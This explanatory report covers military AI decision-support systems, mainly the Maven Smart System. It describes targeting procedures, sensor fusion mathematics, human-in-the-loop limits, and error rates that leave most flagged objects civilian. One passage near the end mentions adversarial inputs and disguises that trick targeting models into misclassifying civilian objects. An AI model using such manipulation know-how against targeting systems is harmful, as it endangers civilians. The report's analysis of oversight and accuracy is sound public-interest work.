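# Military decision-support systems and meaningful human control

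## What is a military decision-support system, and where do people decide?

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses information and makes recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems for supply, maintenance and war games as well as for combat. The most disputed use is targeting, which means choosing what to attack and how. A DSS might label a vehicle in drone video as a rocket launcher, or rank buildings by their value to the enemy, and a person then decides whether to attack.

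These systems predate the current interest in AI. Early ones followed rules that experts wrote by hand. Recent ones use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples, and some use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes three functions. A DSS can filter and flag existing information, forecast events such as an enemy troop movement, and recommend actions, including nominating a target. Some systems do only one of these.

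Several armies already use decision-support systems in war. Ukrainian gunners use Kropyva and GIS Arta, which combine radar, drone footage and other sources and pass Russian positions to artillery units in real time. Nadibaidze notes their nickname, "artillery Uber", in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*. American analysts and commanders have the Maven Smart System, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, see a shift in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from AI inside single weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations.

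Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, lists the two technologies as separate concerns in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI.

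If a DSS mistakes a civilian for a fighter, nobody is harmed until a person believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that made the same mistake would attack the civilian unless something stopped it. The safety of a DSS therefore depends heavily on whether its users can challenge or ignore a bad recommendation, which in turn depends on where in the process they make decisions and what information they have.

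### The targeting cycle

In an invented example, a NATO force is at war, and the enemy may be storing artillery rockets in a warehouse beside the railway in a small town. The officers handling this target would work through the targeting cycle, the steps from setting aims to assessing the result of an attack. Armies divide the cycle differently, and the six phases below come from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

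In the first phase, the commander of the joint force decides what the operation should achieve, such as cutting the enemy's supply of rockets. No one has identified the warehouse yet. The commander works within "target sets", broad classes of target that the alliance's member governments have approved. Blanchard and Bruun think that AI support for setting such high-level aims is still largely an aspiration, although war games run on software may already influence these decisions indirectly.

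Most of the scrutiny happens in the second phase, target development. An intelligence analyst notices heavy lorries arriving at the warehouse after dark. She has to establish what the building is, exactly where it is, what it is used for and why it matters to the enemy, and she writes a description of it. The warehouse then goes on a list of candidate targets. Her colleagues on the intelligence staff check whether the supporting reports are accurate, while a targeting officer works out how the building fits into the enemy's supply system and whether hitting it would serve the commander's aims. A legal adviser reviews whether an attack would be lawful and can ask for more intelligence before giving an opinion.

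A validation board then decides whether the warehouse is a valid target. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if it needs special limits, such as no attack while the market next door is open. A protected place such as a working hospital belongs on a no-strike list.

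This second phase is also where a DSS can most influence what follows. Blanchard and Bruun point to reported systems that nominate people as targets because their patterns of behaviour correlate with those of known suspects. Something similar could have happened with the warehouse. Instead of the analyst noticing the lorries herself, a program may have compared the traffic at every large building in the district with the traffic at known rocket stores and shown her the five closest matches. She would still do all her checks on those five buildings, but whether she looked at the others would depend on her time and her orders.

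In the third phase the staff work out how to attack. They match weapons to the building and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended deaths, injuries and destruction that the strike might cause. If there are flats across the road, they may propose a smaller bomb or a different hour. Software helps here too. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target. NATO has long relied on a formal method for estimating collateral damage, which it says should "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". The same promise is standard for every DSS, and it was made about damage estimates well before machine learning became a concern.

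In the fourth phase, the commander sets priorities among the nominated targets and approves a final list, which then counts as a formal order to the air, land and naval commands. By this time the warehouse is one entry on a list, with its own folder. The lawyer has given advice, but the commander is responsible for targeting. For some sensitive targets, the decision goes higher, to NATO's strategic headquarters or to national governments.

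In phase five, an air command plans the mission and sends an aircraft. Under NATO doctrine, those carrying out the attack should still cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. So a pilot who sees families queuing outside the warehouse should break off the attack. In phase six, analysts assess the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again.

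The legal questions that run through all this come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. Three of its rules matter most for targeting:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch a strike if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
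- **Precautions:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

Under the first rule, somebody must establish whether the warehouse really contains rockets. Under the second, they must weigh the military value of destroying the rockets against the likely deaths in the flats. Under the third, they should check again before the bomb falls. The ICRC holds that people remain legally responsible for these decisions whatever software they use.

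### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The account so far assumes what military planners call deliberate targeting, in which staff know about a target early enough to put it in a plan. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, such planning normally looks 72 to 96 hours ahead. It produces the air tasking order, the schedule of missions for a single day. About five of these orders are usually in progress at once. While crews fly today's missions, staff are assessing the results of an earlier order, writing tomorrow's and preparing the two after that.

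NATO wants its staffs to prepare for targeting in peacetime because detailed analysis takes so long, so a target folder may be years old when a war starts. People then have plenty of time to study a building, but its use may change in the meantime. In the hours before a planned strike, they therefore need to look at the building again as well as read the folder.

Now suppose that at ten past two in the afternoon a drone sees a rocket launcher drive out of the warehouse. The launcher is not on today's order and it will be under cover again soon. This calls for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that staff identify too late to plan for, or whose circumstances have changed since they made the plan. The Air Force divides the work into six steps, often called the kill chain:

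1. **Find:** a sensor detects something that may be a target.
2. **Fix:** staff confirm what it is and exactly where it is.
3. **Track:** sensors keep it in view as it moves.
4. **Target:** staff choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval.
5. **Engage:** a commander's order goes to the weapon's operator, who carries out the attack.
6. **Assess:** staff look at the result and decide whether to recommend another attack.

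The US Air Force says this process differs from deliberate targeting only in the timing of the steps. In the fourth step, staff have to consult the law of war, the rules of engagement (the force's own limits on when it may fire), the no-strike list and the restricted list, estimate collateral damage, and pick a weapon. The Air Force expects this step to take the longest in many cases. It also accepts that the whole chain may have to be over "in minutes", and advises commanders to have their staff do the steps at the same time where they can.

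The substance of a lawyer's review probably changes at least somewhat when the time for it shrinks from three days to four minutes, because the lawyer usually can no longer ask for another drone flight over the warehouse.

The person who approves a strike also varies. The joint commander approves the target list for planned strikes in advance. For fleeting targets, the Air Force recommends delegating authority to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation, which can mean the officer running that day's operations. When an armed drone finds the target itself, the last steps before the attack may happen without a long approval process. The Air Force warns that staff who get absorbed in the daily rhythm can lose sight of the commander's purpose and slide into "blind target servicing".

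Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap in practice. Planners may prepare an attack on a building days ahead, keep watching it, and strike only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. The two categories differ in how much warning the staff had. The Air Force specifically calls it a mistake to assume that "deliberate" means a fixed target and "dynamic" a moving one. A DSS can be useful in both cases, but when time is short, people have fewer chances to check its output against other information.

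### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military AI often sort systems by the human's place in a "loop" of finding, deciding and attacking. With a human *in* the loop, no attack happens until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human *out* of the loop, the system attacks and nobody can intervene; a buried landmine is the simplest case.

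A single machine can move between these arrangements. The American Patriot missile system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a manual mode in which it detects and selects a target but leaves the firing to its operator. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages the target independently. An operator who is still watching and able to stop it is then on the loop rather than in it. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that there is no clear boundary between a DSS and an autonomous weapon, because much depends on how a force configures the system and what orders its operators have. It also matters how a DSS is connected to weapons. In some experimental programmes, the software that makes recommendations can also cue a weapon automatically for the human user, which leaves fewer steps between a wrong output and an attack.

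A DSS for targeting normally has a human in the loop, and armed forces tend to cite that fact when critics raise the subject of killer robots. But the phrase means only that a person approves an attack before it happens, regardless of how well that person can judge it. Nadibaidze points out that having a human present does not guarantee that the human exercises judgement suited to the situation. Blanchard and Bruun argue that when speed is high and operators trust the software too much, they may approve its recommendations passively, and the force is then in effect using the DSS as an autonomous weapon.

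Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement, so telling officers to distrust the machine does not solve the problem by itself. Critics usually ask instead for *meaningful human control*, which means that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. There is no agreement on how much is enough.

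Even alert and unhurried reviewers would face another difficulty, because a DSS is supposed to leave things out. No analyst can watch all the drone video or read all the intercepted messages, so the software cuts them down to what seems relevant. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a design choice can therefore produce a misleading picture without any technical fault or human error. In the invented case, the analyst checked the five buildings on her screen, the lawyer read the folder on one of them, the warehouse, and the commander approved a list that included it. Each of them could have said no to the warehouse, but none of them saw the traffic records that the program had set aside. When software selects what people see, it is unclear how much their approval decides.

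## How does a fusion architecture turn sensor data into a recommendation?

In the invented warehouse case, software had to find lorries in drone video, work out which sightings were of the same lorry, and link each lorry to a building in a database before another program could pick out five buildings for the analyst. This earlier work is *fusion*, which means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. The *fusion architecture* is the arrangement of data feeds, models, databases and screens that turns raw reports into a recommendation.

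Engineers usually describe fusion with a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), an American military research body that set up a fusion group in the 1980s. The most common version has five levels, numbered zero to four.

| JDL level | Question at this level | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signal | Is there anything in this raw data? | A patch of pixels differs from the road around it |
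| 1: object | What is it, where is it and where is it going? | A heavy lorry at the east gate, moving slowly |
| 2: situation | How do the objects relate to one another? | Lorries from a known rocket depot call here at night |
| 3: impact | What is likely to happen next, and what would a strike change? | The rockets could reach the front by Friday |
| 4: process refinement | What should the sensors look at now? | Send the drone back at midnight |

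Several researchers later proposed adding a level for the human user, whom the original model left out. The levels do not always run in order, since a tentative assessment at level 2 can prompt further sensor collection at level 0. But recommendations to strike come from levels 2 and 3, and an officer reviewing a recommendation usually cannot see what happened at levels 0 and 1.

The methods that the Maven Smart System (MSS) uses at each step are mostly secret. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, leaves out the details because the US military still uses the system. But the standard methods of data fusion are public, and they show which steps depend on people's choices.

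### Ingest and detection

The first step is ingest, which brings data in and converts it to a common format. A drone sends video, a radar sends ranges and bearings, and an intercepted phone call is an audio file with a rough location. To compare them, software needs at least a time, a place and a source for each, in the same units. If one feed records local time and another Greenwich time, one lorry can appear as two, an hour apart. If the conversion drops the 300-metre margin of error from a radio fix, every later step will treat an approximate position as exact.

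People used to do most of this by hand, and many still do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, calls this "swivel chair" analysis in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Analysts read several screens and retype what they see into another system. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that before such software, his people spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the other 97 percent gathering data. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

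At this layer, people mainly choose which sources to connect. Somebody decides that a feed is worth the cost, and somebody else, often in another agency, decides whether to release it. GAO found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing command data. An approver cannot tell from a map which sources are missing. If nobody connected the town's register of schools and clinics, the street beside the warehouse looks empty even if there is a school or clinic on it.

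The next step is detection by a computer-vision model, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures what objects such as rocket launchers look like from above. It draws a box round each object it detects and attaches a label and a score between 0 and 1. Developers or users set a threshold, and the software hides anything that scores below it. If the model scores a long vehicle outside the warehouse at 0.62 for "launcher", the analyst sees a box marked "launcher" at a threshold of 0.6 but nothing at 0.7. A lower threshold misses fewer real launchers but produces more false alarms. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that about 62% of the things scoring 0.62 turn out to be launchers.

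The list of labels matters as much as the threshold. A model can assign only the categories its trainers gave it, so if they left out mobile cranes, it may label a crane as a launcher. In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and runs Maven's detection programme. As its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth spoke of training models "for the pieces of equipment or even behaviors that we want to prioritize", according to Executive Gov (2025). Models may therefore fail to detect vehicles that nobody has prioritised.

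Soldiers also have some control at this layer, because MSS lets users choose which algorithms to run on their data. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that a detector did worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Other operators switched detectors off when they saw accuracy fall. These soldiers could exercise real control because they worked closely enough with the imagery to notice the problems. A general approving a strike several steps later might not learn that they had switched a detector off.

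### Is it the same lorry?

The association step determines whether two reports are about the same object. For example, a drone might place a launcher at a point on the road, with a typical error of 20 metres, while a radio intercept places a transmitter 150 metres further along, with a typical error of 100 metres. The software compares the gap with the combined error. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(20² + 100²), or about 102 metres. The gap is about 1.5 times the combined error, which is ordinary for two fixes on one vehicle. If the gap were 400 metres, the ratio would be nearly four, and most systems would treat the reports as separate objects.

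Engineers have to choose the cut-off, which they call a gate. A wide gate might combine reports of a bread van and a passing patrol's radio into one "launcher with military radio" that never existed. A narrow gate might count one launcher as two, making the enemy look twice as strong. Even with a sensible gate, a match means only that two reports *could* be about the same thing, and on a busy street twenty vehicles might fall within the gate.

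Tracking links detections of the same object over time. The software predicts where the lorry should be by now, looks for a new detection nearby, and estimates a position between the two, closer to the more certain one. The best-known method is the Kalman filter. If the prediction is 1,000 metres along the road, give or take 30, and the camera's reading is 1,050, give or take 15, the filter gives the camera's reading four times the weight of the prediction and puts the lorry at 1,040.

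Tracking fails mostly when the camera loses sight of a vehicle. If two lorries drive under a railway bridge and come out in the opposite order, the software can attach the track that began at a rocket depot to the other lorry, which is carrying potatoes. Designers decide how long a track may last without a new sighting before the software drops it. If the limit is long, the reviewer sees one unbroken line on the map, even though the camera recorded two separate stretches with a gap between them.

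The software then links what it has tracked to entries in a database. The warehouse's record has a number, a category, and perhaps a last review date or a place on the no-strike list. If the record is out of date, even good new imagery can be misread. When an eight-year-old entry says "military store", every lorry that calls there looks like military traffic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary US assessment of the February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, pointed to outdated maps that did not reflect the site's civilian use. People choose how often to review such records and whether the screen shows the last review date.

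### Counting one report twice

By this stage several reports may bear on the warehouse, and the system has to combine them. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the building is military before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio measures the report's strength by how many times more likely that report would be if the building were military than if it were civilian. With several reports, the software multiplies the prior odds by each report's ratio in turn.

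Suppose one in ten buildings of this type is military, so the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. An analyst reports guards at the gate, and such a report is six times as likely if the building is military as if it is not. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 6/15, or 40%. A second report arrives, also six times as likely if the building is military. If it is independent of the first, the odds rise to 36 to 9, or 4 to 1, and the probability is 80%.

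Suppose the second report is a summary by an officer who had only read the first one. He would have written the same summary whether the building was military or not, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the first, and the probability that the building is military should stay at 40%. Software that treats the two reports as independent will multiply the odds by six again and display 80%. Of a hundred buildings with this evidence, a commander who trusted the screen would expect about 20 to be civilian, but about 60 would be.

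Most real cases fall between an independent report and a copy. Two analysts may judge the same video separately but both be misled by its bad camera angle. If the second analyst's report, *given the first*, is only twice as likely for a military building as for a non-military one, the odds that the building is military are 12 to 9, a probability of about 57%. The formula requires this conditional ratio, which is often hard to estimate.

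The usual remedy is to record where every report came from, so that software or an analyst can recognise a copy. But fusion systems pass data to one another. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* notes that Maven's detections go into multiple other platforms. An analyst who finds a launcher in two tools has not confirmed it if both display the same detection.

Someone also has to choose the prior. If only one building in a hundred is military, two independent reports raise the probability to about 27%, well short of 80%. A program that picks out buildings because they resemble known rocket stores may have no explicit prior, but its designers' choice of training examples and alert threshold still builds in an assumption about how rare rocket stores are.

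### From an object to a proposed strike

A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular person, object or place. An analyst can write one, or a program can generate one when an object meets certain conditions. For example, the object might have to be at least 75% likely to be military, belong to an approved target set, and not be on the no-strike list. The 75% threshold turns a probability into a yes or no. The warehouse passes at 80% if it has two independent reports. It should fail at 40% if one report is a copy of the other, but it passes if the software counts the copy as a second independent report. The reviewer then sees a nomination, but may not see the probability behind it. Officers set the threshold and could lower it to get more targets.

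Once there is a target, software can rank the ways of hitting it. For example, a fighter aircraft with a small bomb might be twelve minutes away, while a rocket battery with a much larger warhead could fire in four. The battery would come first in a list sorted by time, but the fighter would come first if the list were sorted by least likely damage to the flats across the road. CSIS writes that MSS users compare options by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel. Its examples, which may not be a full list, don't include expected civilian harm, though staff have to estimate that harm anyway. Whoever sets the default order still has some influence over a commander in a hurry.

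The last layer is the display, which MSS tailors to each user's role and security clearance. Probasco credits this feature with letting allies share the system. It also means that an analyst and an approver may see different versions of the same target. The analyst might see the video, the score and both reports, while the approver sees a red symbol with a name and a recommended weapon. The request for approval goes up the chain of command through the software, much as it used to on paper. By the time the approver judges that symbol, engineers, data owners and staff officers have already chosen the sources, labels, thresholds and priors that produced it.

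### Maven as built

Project Maven began in 2017 with detection alone. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Satellites made the problem worse. According to CSIS, a satellite company estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Google was an early contractor, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a protest letter in 2018 (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*), and the company did not renew its contract. Palantir, a data-integration firm, became the main industry partner.

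The map and the approval workflow took shape in exercises called Scarlet Dragon, run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. At least 21 companies helped develop MSS. Every 90 days their programmers gave soldiers new versions to test, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco thinks this close collaboration probably explains why the workflow fitted the corps's existing procedures so well. The corps moved its own chain of approval into the software rather than giving the software authority to approve.

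The name "Maven" has covered two efforts since about 2022. NGA took charge of the detection models, and its programme is now called NGA Maven. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for MSS, the Palantir platform, which takes in Maven's detections and many other feeds. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS takes that figure from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and cites industry sources as saying the number has since grown significantly.

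Yellow boxes mark possible targets in drone or satellite video on the user's screen. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how a user turns one into a detection and moves it into a workflow with a "left click, right click, left click." The software then proposes courses of action and helps to identify the best aircraft or weapon (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The user selects a course of action, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Stanley said this had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

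Users still validate the labels and choose the options, and a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who saw the video were wrong to conclude that AI was running the war in Iran. Before there was a single system, moving detections by hand was slow and caused mistakes, but it also put the target in front of more people, some of whom had different data. When everyone works from one fused picture, a second officer's agreement is probably weaker evidence than it used to be, because both officers are relying on the same data.

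### What the language models add

MSS has also included large language models since November 2024, when Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects the models to MSS. Claude was the first model from a leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026, the Pentagon ordered its removal after a dispute over permitted uses.

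According to Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS, Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of language models without writing code. So an officer can type a question about the battlefield and get an answer with proposed courses of action. Klare reports that commanders can have the system generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

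In JDL terms, computer vision is used mostly at levels 0 and 1. Language models let software do more of the work at levels 2 and 3, which analysts used to handle mostly by reading and arguing. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

Outputs of that kind are harder to check. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but to check a claim that twelve sites matter most to the enemy, she would have to read much of what the model read. The wording of the question is another human choice that the approver may never see. Someone who asks "Which of these buildings support the rocket units?" has already assumed that some of them do, unlike someone who asks "What are these buildings for?" A model that reads six summaries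 of one report may also write a fluent paragraph in which a claim about the warehouse appears to have six independent sources.

It is uncertain how much commanders rely on this layer. Much of the public detail comes from Palantir, and its best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed features the company was still planning. CSIS says only that the models "appear" to add these abilities.

### Intelligence that no person has touched

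NGA already issues some intelligence products with no human author. Whitworth said the agency did this routinely and had adopted a standard template to mark each product that "has not been touched by human hands", Executive Gov reported. In remarks carried by the naval history blog Station HYPO, he called the products "100 percent machine-generated" and said it was important that combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president know what they were reading.

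In May 2025 Whitworth had also acknowledged that a threat the models predict needs some corroboration before the agency briefs a commander or the president on it. It is not obvious how to reconcile the two statements. The automatic products may cover only routine matters, or NGA may expect readers to look for corroboration themselves.

The label is accurate, and it is most useful if it stays attached when another system ingests the product. An analyst can then recognise that a "report" about the warehouse is a Maven detection written up in prose. If conversion to a common format removes the label, the product becomes equivalent to the copied second report in the Bayes example, even if nobody has acted dishonestly.

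### From experiment to permanent programme

MSS had about 50,000 users in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). NGA counts the users of its own Maven programme separately. It reported 20,000 in May 2025 (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025), and its deputy director told Congress in 2026 that the number was over 30,000 (Markham, *National Security Space Programs*, 2026). Writers sometimes confuse the two counts. CSIS estimated 80,000 MSS users by starting from 20,000 in May 2025, which may have been NGA's number.

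Many of the newer users have little to do with targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, force readiness and budget data among the current uses. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) announced that all its operational reporting would go through an application inside MSS from July. The Army is preparing a standard eight-hour course for operators (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*), which is probably long enough to teach the controls but seems short for teaching operators when to doubt a yellow box.

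Palantir's contract for MSS was worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a *program of record*, an established programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. His memo also transfers management of the system from NGA to the CDAO. About a week before the September deadline, Harper reported the order but did not say that it had been completed.

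Feinberg promised that the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. If it does, reviewers may benefit more from those than from the extra money. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said that the armed services do not really begin formal training and maintenance until a system becomes a program of record. She added that Maven had probably grown so fast because it had so little structure, and wondered whether the change would stifle it. In the same article, a former senior defence official distinguished between a system that gives commanders a shared picture and one from which they command. The official said that moving MSS from the first role to the second would be "a big deal".

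### The wider network

CJADC2, the acronym in Feinberg's directive, stands for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It is the Pentagon's long-term plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to share data with allies. It is a concept rather than a single system. Feinberg wants AI-enabled decision-making at its centre, and in his memo he asks for a study of whether MSS should move permanently into a CJADC2 office. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

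When GAO examined CJADC2 in April 2025, almost a year before the memo, the Pentagon had already listed twelve functions for the systems in the network. Several are steps in the fusion pipeline, such as ingesting data, tracking targets persistently and generating courses of action. But GAO found no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their own projects contributed. The commands and services were building largely separate systems and did not widely share what they learned from experiments.

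GAO also reported technical obstacles to fusion. Older weapons systems have their own data formats, and contractors often use proprietary interfaces that make it hard to connect one program to another. Officials in several organisations worried about becoming dependent on a single software supplier. Such dependence matters for oversight as well as cost, because outsiders may find it hard to examine how a proprietary system merges reports. The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly with the other. In early 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation for a framework as open. Feinberg's memo does order a plan to speed up CJADC2 and consider putting one manager in charge, which would address part of the criticism.

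### Ukraine's Delta and NATO's version of Maven

Ukraine's main fusion system, Delta, began on the front line with Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that built and flew drones. The defence ministry later took over the system. Soldiers open it in a web browser on a laptop, tablet or phone and see a shared map with drone video, satellite images and sightings by other units. Software can mark vehicles in the video, but much of the information comes from people who typed in what they saw. This makes association a particular problem for Delta. If three platoons report the same tank from three sides, someone has to notice the duplication or the map will show three tanks.

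NATO bought its own version of MSS from Palantir in 2025, and according to NATO (2026) the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Its design is close to the American one, but the alliance's members own much of the data. Each government decides what to share, and NATO stressed respect for "national sovereignty" in its announcement. A NATO commander's map therefore depends on the disclosure rules of 32 countries as well as on sensors and algorithms. Two allies might also pass on the same American satellite detection under their own names, and the software would count the detection twice unless it recorded each report's original source.

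## How accurate are the recommendations, and have they reduced civilian harm?

Public figures for the accuracy of military targeting software are scarce and mostly old. The best known come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary of it, soldiers working from several kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow.

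Other accuracy figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80% for the first algorithm, a week into its combat trials in the Middle East. Katrina Manson's history of the programme puts the first generation of models below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The Intercept cited her figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relayed them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of Manson's book, adds that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. CSIS wrote in 2026 that the performance of MSS had by all accounts improved dramatically, but it gave no error rate and was discussing how much work a small targeting team could get through, not how often the system's detections were right.

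These numbers are hard to read as a trend because "accuracy" can mean different things. Engineers use *recall* for the share of real tanks that the software finds, and *precision* for the share of its "tank" labels that are correct. A detector that labels every vehicle a tank has perfect recall but is useless. Bloomberg's 60% seems to be recall, whereas "more than half wrong" describes precision.

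An accuracy percentage also means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to stills, vehicles or hours of video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Maven's early algorithms judged each still of a video separately, so the boxes around detected objects flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. If errors are independent, software that finds a vehicle in 60% of stills will almost certainly find it at least once in ten stills. But if the software also has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each still, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless vehicle at least once in a hundred stills, which is a few seconds of video. Real errors are not independent, because the cause of an error in one still, such as snow on a vehicle, is usually present in the next.

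Soldiers may still do better with the software than alone, even though it recognizes 60% of tanks and they recognize 84%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only about 6 tanks in 100. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human analyst had seen. But the software also adds false alarms of its own.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

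False alarms matter because military objects are rare in most places where people live. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects in a district and 1% of them are military. If it detects 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, it would flag 90 military objects and 495 civilian ones.

If software scans 100 military objects and 9,900 civilian ones, and flags 90 of the military objects and 495 of the civilian ones as military, only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. Yet it has classified 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A commander therefore cannot use an accuracy figure alone, such as the 90% that Israeli officers reportedly attributed to Lavender, to work out how many of the flagged targets are wrong.

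The next table changes one number at a time.

| Case (10,000 objects) | True flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Software detects every military object | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| Half of all objects are military | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Finding the last ten military objects barely helps, but cutting false alarms by 90% helps a lot. The final row applies the same software as the first to something like the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv in 2022. The arithmetic supports an argument that Manson heard from people in the US military and repeated in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). In a war at sea, commanders might declare a stretch of water hostile after giving civilian ships time to leave. Algorithms that can only tell that *something*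 is there might then be good enough, though they would not be in a city.

Analysts do check the flags. In the first row, if they keep 90% of the true flags and reject 90% of the false ones, they pass on 81 military objects and about 50 civilian ones, so 38% of what reaches the approver is still civilian. The real share may be higher, because the civilian objects the software wrongly flags are probably the ones that look most military, and analysts may also find them harder than average to identify.

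Flagging an object is separate from striking it, and a correct label does not make the object a lawful target. For example, a detector can correctly identify a truck without giving any information about who is driving it.

### New terrain, decoys and old records

Software trained in one setting often does worse in another, which engineers call *distribution shift*. When the US Army began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 correctly labelled images. The team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. Officers also gathered more satellite pictures and called technology companies to have algorithms retrained overnight.

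Small changes in conditions can make an algorithm fail. On experimental drone boats, sea spray on the lens sometimes stopped an algorithm from following a ship. Training on footage from the place where the software will be used does not guarantee good results either. Maven's developers trained their first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but operators there still found the software useless at first.

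An enemy can also cause these failures deliberately. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns of adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model give the wrong answer, such as classifying civilian infrastructure as military. She also worries that a system may learn the wrong lesson from real deception. If fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, the software might start to treat all such vehicles as suspect. In the table's terms, hiding tanks lowers the detection rate, but disguising them as lorries can also raise the false-alarm rate, because ordinary lorries then resemble targets.

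Better image recognition does not correct an incorrect record. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school at Minab stood inside a military compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

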